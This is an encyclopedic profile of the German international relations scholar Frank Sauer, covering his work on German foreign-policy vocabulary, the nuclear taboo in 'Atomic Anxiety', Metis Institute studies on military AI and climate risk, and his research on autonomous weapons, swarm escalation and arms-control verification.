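# Frank Sauer: career, research and advisory work

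## Who is Frank Sauer, and what did he work on in Frankfurt?

Frank Sauer is a German scholar of international relations who works on nuclear weapons and military uses of artificial intelligence and robotics. He studied and earned his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt. He is now head of research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight at Bundeswehr University Munich, which writes studies mainly for practitioners. According to his Metis Institute profile, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, his research with the political scientist Elvira Rosert on regulating autonomous weapons won the Bernard Brodie Prize in 2022. He has also testified before the German parliament, spoken at the United Nations in Geneva, and sat on expert panels, including a working group on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project for a combat aircraft and accompanying uncrewed systems. Many Germans know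 him from television talk shows and from *Sicherheitshalber*, a podcast on security and defence that he co-hosts.

Much of his later work is part of the debate on autonomous weapons. In this debate, autonomy means that a machine rather than a human selects a target and engages it, two steps that specialists call the critical functions. A drone that flies itself to a given spot and waits for an operator to choose the target is not autonomous in this sense, but a munition that circles over an area and strikes whatever matches a stored radar signature is. Advocates of regulation demand meaningful human control, by which they mean that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force. One way to arrange this is to have a "human in the loop", a person who must act or approve before the weapon engages, though someone with two seconds to approve a machine's suggestion has little control.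 States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

Sauer has used the German academic title Privatdozent (PD) since February 2023. Scholars may use it if they have the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a subject independently, but do not hold a professor's chair. That right comes with the habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate that scholars usually earn with a second large piece of research.

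### Studies and doctorate

Sauer studied political science, sociology, philosophy and international law at Frankfurt, where he earned a Dr. phil. The London Speaker Bureau's promotional biography, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, gives his year of birth as 1980. Neither the Metis Institute's profile nor Sauer's *List of Publications* gives the year of his doctorate, the title of his thesis or the names of his supervisors.

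It is also unclear whether Sauer's 2015 book *Atomic Anxiety*, on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, is his published thesis. Neither the publisher's description nor his own list identifies it as one. It may be, since German doctoral candidates generally have to publish their theses, the subject suits a doctorate, and he presented a conference paper under nearly the same title in August 2014. The publisher's author note already calls him "Dr", so he probably received the degree in 2015 or earlier.

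Sauer was writing for policymakers by his mid-twenties. He lists a July 2005 paper for the policy planning staff of the German Foreign Office. It discussed what Germany could do after that spring's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states had failed to agree on a substantive final document. That year he and Elmar Brok, a Christian Democratic member of the European Parliament, also wrote a pamphlet on why Germany could not do without the European Union. He later served as associate editor of the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen*, the leading German journal of international relations, according to an undated biography on nonproliferation-elearning.eu.

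### The vocabulary of German foreign policy

Sauer wrote his first substantial academic publications as part of a group around Gunther Hellmann, a Frankfurt professor of political science. The other members were Christian Weber and Sonja Schirmbeck. Hellmann's fields include German foreign policy and pragmatism as a theory of international relations, according to *Prof. Dr. Gunther Hellmann*, a profile from the Frankfurt research centre Normative Orders.

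The group studied whether unification had changed Germany's foreign policy, a question that had occupied German scholars since 1990. West Germany had a reputation for restraint and for acting through NATO and the European Community. Some scholars saw continuity after unification, while others thought Germany was starting to act like a large state. Policy decisions did not settle the question because each could be interpreted in two ways. German aircraft took part in the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which could be seen as loyalty to allies or a new readiness to use force. The government's refusal to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 could reflect the old restraint or a new willingness to defy Washington.

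Hellmann, Weber, Schirmbeck and Sauer developed a language-based approach to foreign-policy identity, which they called vocabulary analysis. Its reasoning is pragmatist: people use words to get things done, so a lasting change in the terms they find natural for their own country is some evidence of a change in what they are ready to do. Hellmann, Weber and Sauer edited a 2008 volume, *Die Semantik der neuen deutschen Außenpolitik*, whose full title, as given in Hellmann (2016), specifies the vocabulary since the mid-1980s. Including some years of West German usage makes it possible to distinguish words that spread after unification from those that were already common.

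The titles of their work show that they found change. In October 2005 the four presented a paper on "normal" and "confident" (*selbstbewusst*) at a conference in Mannheim. When the article appeared in the journal *Politische Vierteljahresschrift* in 2007, the two words were "confident" and "proud". Hellmann, Weber and Sauer titled their conclusion to the 2008 volume "A new, more independent Germany". The article's subtitle describes the vocabulary as a *Fährte* (an animal's track) of reorientation. That seems about the right strength for the claim, because a government can call its country proud and go on voting with its allies as before. Talk may precede policy, follow it or replace it, and showing which would take a separate study of decisions alongside the study of words.

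### Nuclear terrorism

In 2007 Sauer also wrote a report for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, *Nuklearterrorismus: Akute Bedrohung oder politisches Schreckgespenst?* ("Nuclear terrorism: imminent threat or political spectre?"). After the attacks of September 2001, many officials and experts had treated a terrorist atomic bomb as a matter of time. The public discussion often confused two different weapons. An atomic bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and can destroy a city centre. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive. It is far easier to make, and it would contaminate an area and frighten people but kill far fewer of them. In another article that year, Sauer discussed both weapons and asked whether such attacks really were "only a question of time".

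Sauer thought a nuclear attack unlikely. In August 2007 he wrote a piece for the *Frankfurter Neue Presse* that ran under a headline calling such an attack unrealistic. A year later he and Carlo Masala, later his co-editor on several handbooks, gave a conference paper titled "Lucky Streak? Why the 'long overdue' act of nuclear terrorism fails to appear".

The question mark in that title is justified, because luck could also explain the absence of an attack. Suppose the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack had been 5 per cent in every year after 2001. There would still have been about a 70 per cent chance of seven years without one (0.95 to the seventh power), so the quiet years alone could not show that the alarm was wrong. A sceptic needs to argue from the difficulty of carrying out an attack. A group has to obtain the material, build a device that works, keep the project secret and deliver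 the bomb. If each of those four stages had a one-in-three chance of success, the whole plot would have about a one-in-eighty chance. The figures are only illustrative, and the stages are not really independent, since thieves who stole a finished warhead would skip the hardest ones. Even so, this kind of reasoning can distinguish an unlikely attack from an overdue one.

Sauer was similarly suspicious of alarm about computers. In his 2008 book chapter "In Bytegewittern?", he questioned the then-current concepts of war and terror in cyberspace. The title plays on Ernst Jünger's First World War memoir *In Stahlgewittern* (*Storm of Steel*).

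### *Atomic Anxiety*

*Die Rückkehr der Bombe?* ("The return of the bomb?"), a short German book published in 2008, had already linked terrorism to the wider question of why nobody uses nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Anxiety*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in October 2015, Sauer narrowed that question to the United States, which dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and has not used one in war since. For four years it was the only state that had any. It later fought long and costly wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, and accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam.

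Scholars have mostly given two explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. The first is deterrence, which holds that leaders refrain because they fear retaliation. This explains American restraint toward the Soviet Union from the later 1950s well, but restraint toward North Vietnam poorly, because North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind, although its allies might have. The second is the nuclear taboo, the norm that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable, which Nina Tannenwald set out at length in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The taboo can explain restraint where retaliation was unlikely, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that American governments have continued to build nuclear weapons, plan for their use and threaten to use them.

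Sauer's own contribution is to focus on "atomic anxiety", his name for the fear that nuclear weapons arouse. Paige Cone, who reviewed the book for H-Net in 2018, described it as a collective fear of death en masse. Sauer looks for this fear in individual decision-makers, above all presidents. Deterrence theory also discusses fear, but usually treats it as an estimate of likely losses, which would be the same for any rational government in the same position. By contrast, a president who dreads nuclear war may hold back even when the expected gains outweigh the losses.

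Sauer then argued that the two standard explanations, deterrence and the taboo, work against each other. Many scholars had assumed that they complement each other, with deterrence restraining leaders from outside and the taboo from within. But deterrence depends on the other side believing that you might use the weapon. A leader who considers its use unthinkable will struggle to make that threat convincing, and the threat becomes less credible as more people learn of the leader's conviction. In the library catalogue summary of the book, *Atomic anxiety* (Sauer, 2016), the taboo is "not stabilizing but hampering deterrence praxis".

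A textbook model of deterrence, not taken from the book, helps show how much the taboo affects the threat. Let *G* be what an adversary would gain from an attack, *C* what it would lose in a nuclear reply, and *p* the probability it assigns to that reply. The threat deters as long as *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. A taboo lowers *p*, so Sauer is right that it weakens the threat. But because *C* is enormous, *p* may have to be very small before deterrence fails, so the taboo can weaken deterrence considerably without making it fail. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point around 1960, that a threat can work even if nobody would carry it out on purpose, as long as a crisis might get out of control.

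#### Kennedy's "Berlin problem"

In August 2014, Sauer presented a paper at a conference in Frankfurt on John F. Kennedy's "Berlin problem" and how the nuclear taboo interferes with deterrence in practice. Berlin is the case that best shows this conflict. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Soviet forces could have quickly overrun its small Western garrison. The American guarantee to the city ultimately rested on a threat to start a nuclear war. In Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have given East Germany control over Western access to the city.

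Kennedy had to persuade Khrushchev that he would go to nuclear war over a road. In July he asked Congress for more conventional troops and for money for fallout shelters. On 13 August East Germany closed the border inside Berlin, and the Western powers let the Wall stand. In October Kennedy approved a sequence of responses to a blocked road, starting with small probing movements and escalating through economic pressure and conventional fighting to nuclear weapons. Each step before the last gave him more time to avoid using nuclear weapons, but it also gave Khrushchev, and nervous allies in Paris and Bonn, a reason to suspect that he never would.

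This fits Sauer's argument, because a president with a nuclear strategy planned largely around not having to carry it out. But Berlin is weak evidence that the taboo was the cause. The Soviet Union could have destroyed much of Western Europe and probably some American cities, so fear of retaliation alone would have made a president with no moral scruples just as cautious. This is consistent with the claim that fear is central to non-use, but it weakens the narrower claim that the taboo interfered with the threat. Korea would separate the two causes better, because the United States had much less retaliation to fear there. Whether or not the taboo hampered deterrence in Berlin, deterrence held, and West Berlin stayed in Western hands.

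#### Reception

The publisher's page for the book carries only praise, as is usual. Cone called it groundbreaking. Elvira Rosert, who later became Sauer's main co-author on autonomous weapons, wrote in *International Affairs* in 2016 that the focus on individuals and their emotions opened new perspectives for research on international norms. Tannenwald's endorsement is the most telling because the book goes against a comfortable reading of her own work. She called the argument "an important challenge" to the usual understanding of both the taboo and deterrence. Sauer's list of publications contains no reply to critics.

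A sceptic would probably object most to the method. Archives preserve what presidents and their advisers said and wrote, but a sentence such as "this would kill millions" can express either dread or sober calculation. To show that dread determined a decision, a historian needs cases where dread and calculation would have led to different choices, and such cases are rare in crises between nuclear powers.

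### Later work on nuclear weapons

Sauer has kept writing about the subject, mostly in shorter pieces. In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's first election had set off a debate about a German bomb, he joined Hellmann, Masala and Reinhard Wolf in arguing on *Spiegel Online* that Germany does not need nuclear weapons. He wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons for the *Handbuch Internationale Beziehungen*, a German handbook of international relations, in 2017 and again for the revised 2024 edition. In 2019 he wrote a chapter on what military AI means for nuclear risk.

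The most direct sequel to the book is a 2020 paper, "Atomic Anxiety in a Hypothetical Second-Use World". It appeared in a report on how to respond if North Korea used a nuclear weapon, published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that works largely for the US government. "Second use" means the first use in war since 1945. The report's aim is in its subtitle, *Minimizing Damage to the Nuclear Taboo*, but Sauer's own theory implies that this would be difficult. A nuclear reply would make a third use easier to imagine. A purely conventional reply would preserve the norm on the American side, but other governments might conclude that they could use a nuclear weapon without receiving one in return. If the taboo and deterrence work against each other, this dilemma is to be expected, and it should be worst just after the taboo has failed once.

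Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the topic a mass audience. On 1 March 2023 Sauer spent 22 minutes on the ZDF talk show *Markus Lanz* discussing the risk of nuclear escalation in the war, and London Speaker Bureau offers lectures by him on how dangerous Vladimir Putin's threats are. He returned to the question in May 2025 in a *Zeit online* piece titled "Aber das Eskalationsrisiko!" ("But the escalation risk!"), and that November he wrote a Metis study on deterrence.

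## What has he done at Bundeswehr University Munich?

Bundeswehr University Munich is one of two universities, along with one in Hamburg, that the German armed forces run for their officers. West Germany founded it in 1973 to give officers and officer candidates an academic education. It has about 2,800 students, including about 250 civilians and 30 officers from other countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Universität der Bundeswehr München*. Its staff teach and do research independently.

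Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, lists Sauer as head of research at the Metis Institute and senior research fellow at the university. None of his published profiles gives the year he came to Munich or the year he became head of research, but he signed the institute's first study in February 2018, so he was working for it by then. A study from November 2022 gives his title as "Dr. habil.", so he had finished his habilitation by that month. He became a Privatdozent (PD) in February 2023, and the undated Völkerrechtsblog entry uses that title, so it can't be older than that. A Privatdozent normally has to keep teaching to keep the title, so Sauer presumably lectures as well, though the profiles mention neither his courses nor the subject of his habilitation.

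### Work with Carlo Masala

Carlo Masala has held the university's chair of international politics since 1 July 2007. Before that he worked in the research department of the NATO Defense College in Rome, from 2006 as its deputy director, according to the Bundesbank's short curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala*. The first publication with Masala on Sauer's list is a newspaper article from February 2008, "Waiting for the bomb". Sauer was still publishing with Hellmann's Frankfurt group that year, so their partnership may well predate Sauer's move to Munich.

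Their main work together is a series of reference books. In 2010 they edited a handbook of international politics with Andreas Wilhelm. In 2014 Sauer co-wrote the opening and closing chapters of a textbook on international security that Masala edited with Sebastian Enskat. They edited the *Handbuch Internationale Beziehungen* in 2017, and Luba von Hauff joined them as an editor for the revised edition of 2024. Both editions include a 35-page chapter by Sauer on nuclear weapons.

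Masala also directs the Metis Institute, co-hosts Sauer's podcast and co-edits three German journals, all of which have published Sauer. Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid in a field as small as German security studies, but it means that an outside judgement of Sauer's work has to come from someone without these ties.

### How the Metis Institute works

Sauer heads research at the Metis Institute under Masala, while Elvira Rosert heads strategy and Konstantinos Tsetsos heads foresight. The institute does research and advises the Policy Department of the Federal Ministry of Defence. It also builds a network of German and foreign partners for Pol II 1, a unit of that department, with an emphasis on strategic foresight. This means working out several plausible futures so that officials have thought about them in advance.

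The institute's best-known product is a series of short studies, free to download and mostly under ten pages. The studies draw on scholarly literature, reports, press articles, and interviews with academics, think-tank analysts and policymakers. They generally omit references, so readers have to write to the author to find out where a claim comes from. Later studies have some footnotes, many of them to earlier Metis studies. The short format suits officials with little time, but the missing references make the studies harder to check than journal articles.

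Studies in the series carry a standard note that the views are the authors' own and not those of the Bundeswehr, the ministry or the university. The Metis Institute's *Zeitenwende* (2022) is some evidence that the note is worth something, even though the ministry is also the client. The title, roughly "turning point", was Chancellor Olaf Scholz's word for the change in German policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the study, Sauer criticised the ministry directly. He wrote that it was more hierarchical than other ministries and that officials smoothed proposals on their way up until no content remained. He wanted fewer units working on the same issue, a culture in which an error does not end a career, and the return of the ministry's policy planning staff. Boris Pistorius, who became defence minister in January 2023, set up a planning and command staff that year, though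 nothing public connects it with the study.

By his own list, Sauer wrote or co-wrote 19 of the first 48 studies. Many deal with new technology, including quantum technologies, commercial spaceflight, uncrewed systems and humanoid robots. The first, the Metis Institute's *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018), was about autonomy in weapon systems. Others are far from his speciality. He covered Islamic State propaganda and the scarcity of food and water in 2018, and global health in July 2019, a few months before Covid-19 appeared. One study, from May 2019, is a short story about a changed climate, and another, from that October, is about what foresight can learn from science fiction. Because nobody can be a specialist in all of these subjects, the studies are better read as briefings, in which a trained researcher sorts other people's findings for officials, than as original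 research.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

The Metis Institute's Study No. 40, *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024), is a strong example of the format. Sauer and his co-author, Julian Werner, thought the war in Ukraine had focused the debate about military AI too narrowly on autonomous weapons. To show what else AI might do, they used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

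Sauer and Werner applied the loop to an imagined infantry operation by the Bundeswehr's Rapid Response Forces Division:

- **Observe.** Software merges what reconnaissance drones see with data from radios, helmet cameras, soldiers' smartphones and satellites.
- **Orient.** It turns the images into 3D models of streets and buildings, and a soldier can ask aloud for a covered approach route. It also classifies what the drones have found and ranks it for targeting.
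- **Decide.** A human commander chooses. The software simulates the options to their conclusion and compares them, which may offset some of the commander's biases.
- **Act.** The software drafts the order and sends it to subordinate units. Soldiers who need terrain data or a weather forecast get it directly instead of asking headquarters.

They call this an ideal scenario and see two ways for it to go wrong. One is to misunderstand the technology. Machine learning is good at finding patterns and optimising, they argue, but a commander in battle mostly faces unclear problems with little data, where people have to imagine what might happen next. They add that machines can neither grasp the legal and ethical consequences of a decision nor bear them. They qualified the first of these arguments with "yet", and it has dated quickly since April 2024. The point about bearing consequences is stronger,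 because no military court can try a program, however capable it becomes.

The other danger is a bad division of labour between people and machines, which they explained using two creatures from Greek myth. The centaur, an image they took from the American analyst Paul Scharre, has a human head on a horse's body. It represents a team in which a person makes the judgements and the machine provides sensors and physical power. In their example, a loitering munition helps to find a target, and a person who knows the situation examines it critically before deciding whether to strike. The minotaur, which they took from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, has a bull's head on a human body. In this case, a battle management system generates targets in quick succession, and a person who is still formally responsible approves each one under so much pressure that they end up trusting the machine blindly.

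Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but they often differ in how much time that person has to check each target. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can check six of them and has to approve or reject the other 54 without a proper check. Sauer and Werner set a more demanding test for meaningful human control. The operators must understand how the system works, be able to predict its effects and be able to step in at any time. Otherwise they cannot take legal and ethical responsibility for what happens. They do not have to steer the weapon by remote control.

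The study's weak spot is that Sauer and Werner name faster cycling through the loop as the main thing armed forces want from AI, but haste is also what turns their centaur into a minotaur. Their own scenario comes close to the minotaur model. In the table comparing the two models, the centaur's machine "presents" data while the minotaur's machine "prioritises" it, yet in the ideal infantry operation the software prioritises targets. A ranked list need not take the decision away from the commander, but a commander who sees ten targets in order of importance will probably start at the top, so whoever designed the ranking has already made part of the choice.

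Sauer and Werner would probably say that only trials can settle such questions, because they mainly advised the Bundeswehr to stop talking about AI and start experimenting with it. In their view, human control has to fit each operation, and soldiers have to train for it. Troops may also reject a tool that looks good in a presentation. In repeated surveys over ten years, members of the US armed forces were more sceptical of autonomy in weapons than the general public was. Experiments also have limits, some of which follow from the study's own warnings. An enemy can feed false data into any step of the loop, and an exercise will reveal this only if someone plays that enemy well. Blind trust in a machine may also take weeks of good results to develop, longer than many exercises last.

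### Climate as a security risk

Sauer's largest project outside military technology was the *Nationale Interdisziplinäre Klimarisiko-Einschätzung* (2025), an assessment of what climate change means for German national security up to 2040. The foreign and defence ministries commissioned it from the Metis Institute, the think tank adelphi research and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The three worked with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Climate action as security policy* (2025), only the United States had commissioned a systematic study of this kind before. Sauer and Tsetsos were its Metis authors. Adelphi's entry for the English edition, Gomolka, Pohl and colleagues (2024), *National Interdisciplinary Climate Risk Assessment*, also lists unnamed BND authors.

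The group treated climate risk as the product of the physical and economic effects of warming and a society's capacity to absorb them. Somalia, which the then foreign minister Annalena Baerbock used as an example in her foreword, shows why both matter. The country had its longest recorded drought between 2021 and 2023. It was importing 90 per cent of its grain from Russia and Ukraine when the war drove up prices, and the terrorist group al-Shabaab tried to use the hardship to recruit young men. For Germany, the group expected more weather disasters at home, price shocks from failed harvests abroad, and tension within the European Union as its southern members suffer most. It also described a dilemma for governments, which have to cut emissions quickly but will fail if voters find the measures unfair.

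Their mandate covered only risks, not recommendations, but they ended by pointing to four fields of action: cutting emissions at home, pressing other countries to do the same, adapting at home, and supporting stability abroad. At the report's presentation, Baerbock called the climate crisis the greatest security threat of the age, while Bruno Kahl, then president of the BND, ranked its consequences among five major external threats, alongside Russia and terrorism. One of the report's most striking estimates, that damage already unavoidable by 2050 would cost six times as much as limiting warming to 2°C, came from a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The journal retracted that paper in December 2025 because of problems with its data and its estimates of uncertainty, though the broader case for prevention does not depend on it.

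The assessment also included a warning that states might try to cool the planet on their own, and Sauer returned to this in the Metis Institute's *Geoengineering-Governance* (2026). The best-known method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. It works fast but leaves the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, so the hidden warming returns quickly if the spraying stops abruptly. While cutting emissions suffers from free riders, who leave the effort to others, spraying has the opposite problem, which economists call the free driver. Suppose three countries want the planet cooler by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, and any of them can afford to do it. The third will cool it by 1.5 degrees, and the other two will have to live with the result, including any change in their rainfall.

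Sauer asked whether arms control offers a model for preventing this. Nuclear weapons treaties work partly because the material is scarce and inspectors can account for it. Sulphur, aircraft and balloons are ordinary civilian goods. So are the graphics cards and software behind military AI, which states have also made little progress in regulating. He therefore recommended that small groups of states take modest steps, such as requiring experiments to be reported and setting up a network of sensors to detect spraying. He hoped these steps might later lead to a binding treaty.

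### Speaking to the public

Sauer hosts the podcast *Sicherheitshalber* with Masala, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, and Thomas Wiegold, a journalist who runs the defence blog *Augen geradeaus!*. The podcast has won several awards. Its title means "to be on the safe side" and contains the German word for security. Sauer also writes for soldiers. In 2024 he and Vanessa Vohs published an article on drones and AI in army reconnaissance in *Der Panzerspähtrupp*, a magazine named after the armoured scout troop.

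He discussed the drawbacks of such work for scholars in a 2024 article in the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen*, in a special issue on the war in Ukraine that Masala co-edited. He was replying to Gunther Hellmann, a former colleague from Frankfurt. *Einleitung zum Sonderheft* (Geis, Deitelhoff and Masala 2024) summarises both positions. Hellmann accepted that publicly funded scholars have a *Bringschuld* towards society, a debt that the debtor must deliver without waiting to be asked. But he wanted the public to respect the fact that research takes time and never reaches a final answer, which makes it poorly suited to talk shows. His example was the televised debate about whether Russia might use nuclear weapons, in which Sauer himself had taken part.

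Sauer agreed that scholars have this obligation but argued that few meet it because universities give them little reason to. Many younger researchers in Germany are on short contracts, and their next job depends mainly on publications. A television appearance takes a day of preparation and may bring a week of online abuse, and a hiring committee can ignore all of it. So demand for sound expertise grows while the people who could provide it stay out of public debate. In his view, German international relations scholarship remains as poorly placed to be of practical use as before.

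This convincingly explains why young scholars keep quiet, but rewarding public work would create another problem. If universities counted media appearances, they would favour people whom producers like to invite, and producers tend to like confident forecasts. Hellmann's worry about television would then also apply to appointments. Giving scholars time for careful public work, through longer contracts or lighter teaching, would avoid some of this. Sauer has an unusual advantage because explaining research to practitioners is part of the Metis Institute's purpose.

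## What has he argued about autonomous weapons, and with whom?

Sauer came to autonomous weapons through his work on remotely piloted drones. He wrote much of his research on autonomous weapons with Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the physicist Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund, and Elvira Rosert, then a junior professor at the University of Hamburg. He has consistently argued that people should keep control over the use of force, but he has changed his mind about what a treaty should require. In 2016 he called for a ban on autonomous weapons. A few years later he wanted a treaty to require human control instead, which would leave some of these weapons legal. Sauer, Schörnig and Altmann all belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so they were taking part in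 the debate they studied.

### Why drones appeal to democracies

Democracies have hardly ever fought one another since 1815, as the political scientist Michael Doyle showed in 1983. One explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought citizens would be very cautious about starting a war they had to fight and pay for. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) pointed out that this caution depends on how much citizens stand to lose. If a weapon lets a government fight without losing soldiers, voters who hate casualties have less reason to object, and a democracy may become readier to attack non-democracies.

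Drones appealed to democracies because they looked cheaper than crewed aircraft, kept pilots out of danger, and could circle for hours until a strike would spare bystanders. Sauer and Schörnig expected each advantage to fade or backfire. Rivals could copy the technology. China began with copies of foreign designs and by 2010 was showing about 25 models at arms fairs. A single Predator or Reaper needed as many as 170 people to fly it, repair it and handle its images. Enemies who could not reach the pilots might instead attack civilians in the pilots' home country. Drones could also make it easier for governments to go to war. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the Libya campaign, partly because it had sent no ground troops.

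The claim about easier wars has some support. In *Killing by Drones*, Rudolf judged that drones appeared to have lowered the American threshold for using force, and that people died in Yemen because the technology made it easy. The evidence for a special link between drones and democracy is weaker. Sauer and Schörnig counted 34 countries with medium or heavy drones, 24 of them democracies. But by the index they used, somewhat more than half of all countries were democracies at the time, and democracies tend to be richer, so they can more easily afford drones. Drones also appeal to autocracies. Russia has since launched tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukraine.

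The philosopher Bradley Strawser had argued the opposite in 2010, saying that a commander who can achieve the same just aim without risking a soldier's life has a duty to do so. Sauer and Schörnig agreed that states owe their troops protection, but they worried that drones could lead to wars that would not otherwise happen. If drones halved the deaths in each operation but governments launched three times as many operations, total deaths would rise by half.

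### When two swarms meet

Sauer and Schörnig had already predicted that armed drones would become autonomous, because a human operator slows them down. Sauer and Altmann worked out what might follow if two armed forces both removed that operator. They published an early version as a blog post, *Speed kills!*, in 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) describes two dangers, an arms race and an accidental war.

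A remotely controlled drone has to wait for its operator's command, while an autonomous one can fire at once. If one side removes the operator, the other will lose engagements unless it does the same, which starts an arms race. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described this pressure in 2016. He said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might face a competitor that was more willing to, and would then have to decide how to compete. A country that took the lead could not expect to keep it for long, because autonomy is largely software, which rivals can copy or steal, and civilian industry supplies much of the rest. For example, the price of lidar, the laser sensor in many self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

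For the accidental war, Altmann and Sauer imagined a severe crisis in which two states have deployed swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, close to each other. It could unfold like this:

1. Each side fears losing its swarm to a first strike, so it programs the drones to dodge or shoot back within a fraction of a second.
2. A drone in swarm A mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket.
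3. Swarm A fires. Swarm B detects an attack and fires back.
4. Swarm A now detects a real attack, which seems to confirm the false alarm, and both swarms keep shooting.
5. When officers on either side look at their screens, they see a battle under way and assume that the enemy started it.

Nobody can test this in advance, because neither side will share its software with the other. Even rare errors matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drone mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 hours of flight. Two swarms of 100 drones each would then produce a false alarm about every 50 hours, or roughly seven in a two-week crisis. Engineers could remove most random errors by making a swarm hold its fire until several drones agree. But that would not help if all the drones mistook the same glint for an attack, and every check would reduce the speed that made the swarm attractive.

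Altmann and Sauer gave civilian examples of programs driving each other to absurd results. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading and an authority that can impose them on everyone, but two hostile states have no such authority above them.

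During the Cold War, people acted as the circuit breaker. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Sauer used the case to show that full automation would remove this human check, though he wrongly placed it during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which took place about six weeks later.

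There are reasons to doubt that swarms would escalate so readily. A state that loses a few cheap drones can wait before responding. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Supporters of autonomy add that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier. Whether it does so depends largely on how states program it, and the race for speed discourages them from programming weapons to wait. Sauer also cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which players put their forces on "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the machines used force when the people in charge had not intended to. The danger seems real to both planners and sceptics,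 but nobody can tell from analogies and simulations how often it would occur.

#### The nuclear side

Sauer discussed the risk autonomous weapons pose to nuclear stability in a chapter for a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and drew on it in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). He worried more about conventional machines that can find nuclear weapons than about letting machines launch them, which almost nobody proposes. One example was Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel the US Navy was testing to track submarines. A country that relies on missile submarines for retaliation might feel pressed to fire before it lost them.

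Experts dispute whether such vessels will ever be able to reliably detect submarines, but Sauer thought that merely suspecting they could would create distrust. Other researchers have suggested AI could make nuclear war less likely by helping early-warning crews recognise false alarms. Both effects are possible, and it is unclear which would be larger.

### Could anyone check a ban?

In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), Sauer called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and he repeated the call with Altmann a year later. They wanted states to act before a clear division emerged between those with such weapons and those without. They rejected a moratorium because it would be too easy to break, and a code of conduct because it would not prevent escalation. The major powers could also agree to keep their swarms apart or to spare nuclear weapons from autonomous attack, but Altmann and Sauer thought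 these powers would have to give up too much military capability. A full ban would require the powers to give up even more, so this objection applies at least as strongly to Altmann and Sauer's own proposal.

Verification is another problem. Cold War inspectors could count missiles, but an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may look identical. The difference might be a single software setting, which a state could change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer proposed checking after an attack instead. The state would keep a record of each weapon's sensor data and the operator's commands. A "glass box", so named because its design would be open to all, would store the time of each attack and a hash of that record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If another state suspected a violation, investigators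 could ask for the record and check it against the stored hash.

This would make forgery difficult, but a state could still refuse to hand over its records, especially in wartime. The records might also show that an operator pressed a button but not that the operator understood the target. And the check would come too late to stop two swarms that had already started fighting.

### A function, not a class of weapon

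In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, and distinguished them from "automatic" defences, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. By 2018 Sauer had dropped this distinction. In a working paper that year for BAKS, the German government's academy for security policy, he treated autonomy as a function that many weapons can have and that a swarm can share.

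Under this functional view, a weapon is autonomous if a machine carries out an attack from finding the target through the critical functions, however old or simple its software. By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Examples include Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, and Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds and attacks radars. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross had adopted versions of this view before Sauer did.

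*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a rival definition from Human Rights Watch, which classifies weapons by the human's role. A weapon can have a human "in the loop" or a human "on the loop", who can override the machine, and a weapon with neither counts as fully autonomous. This definition is easier to picture, but the functional one makes it clearer which decisions a law has to cover.

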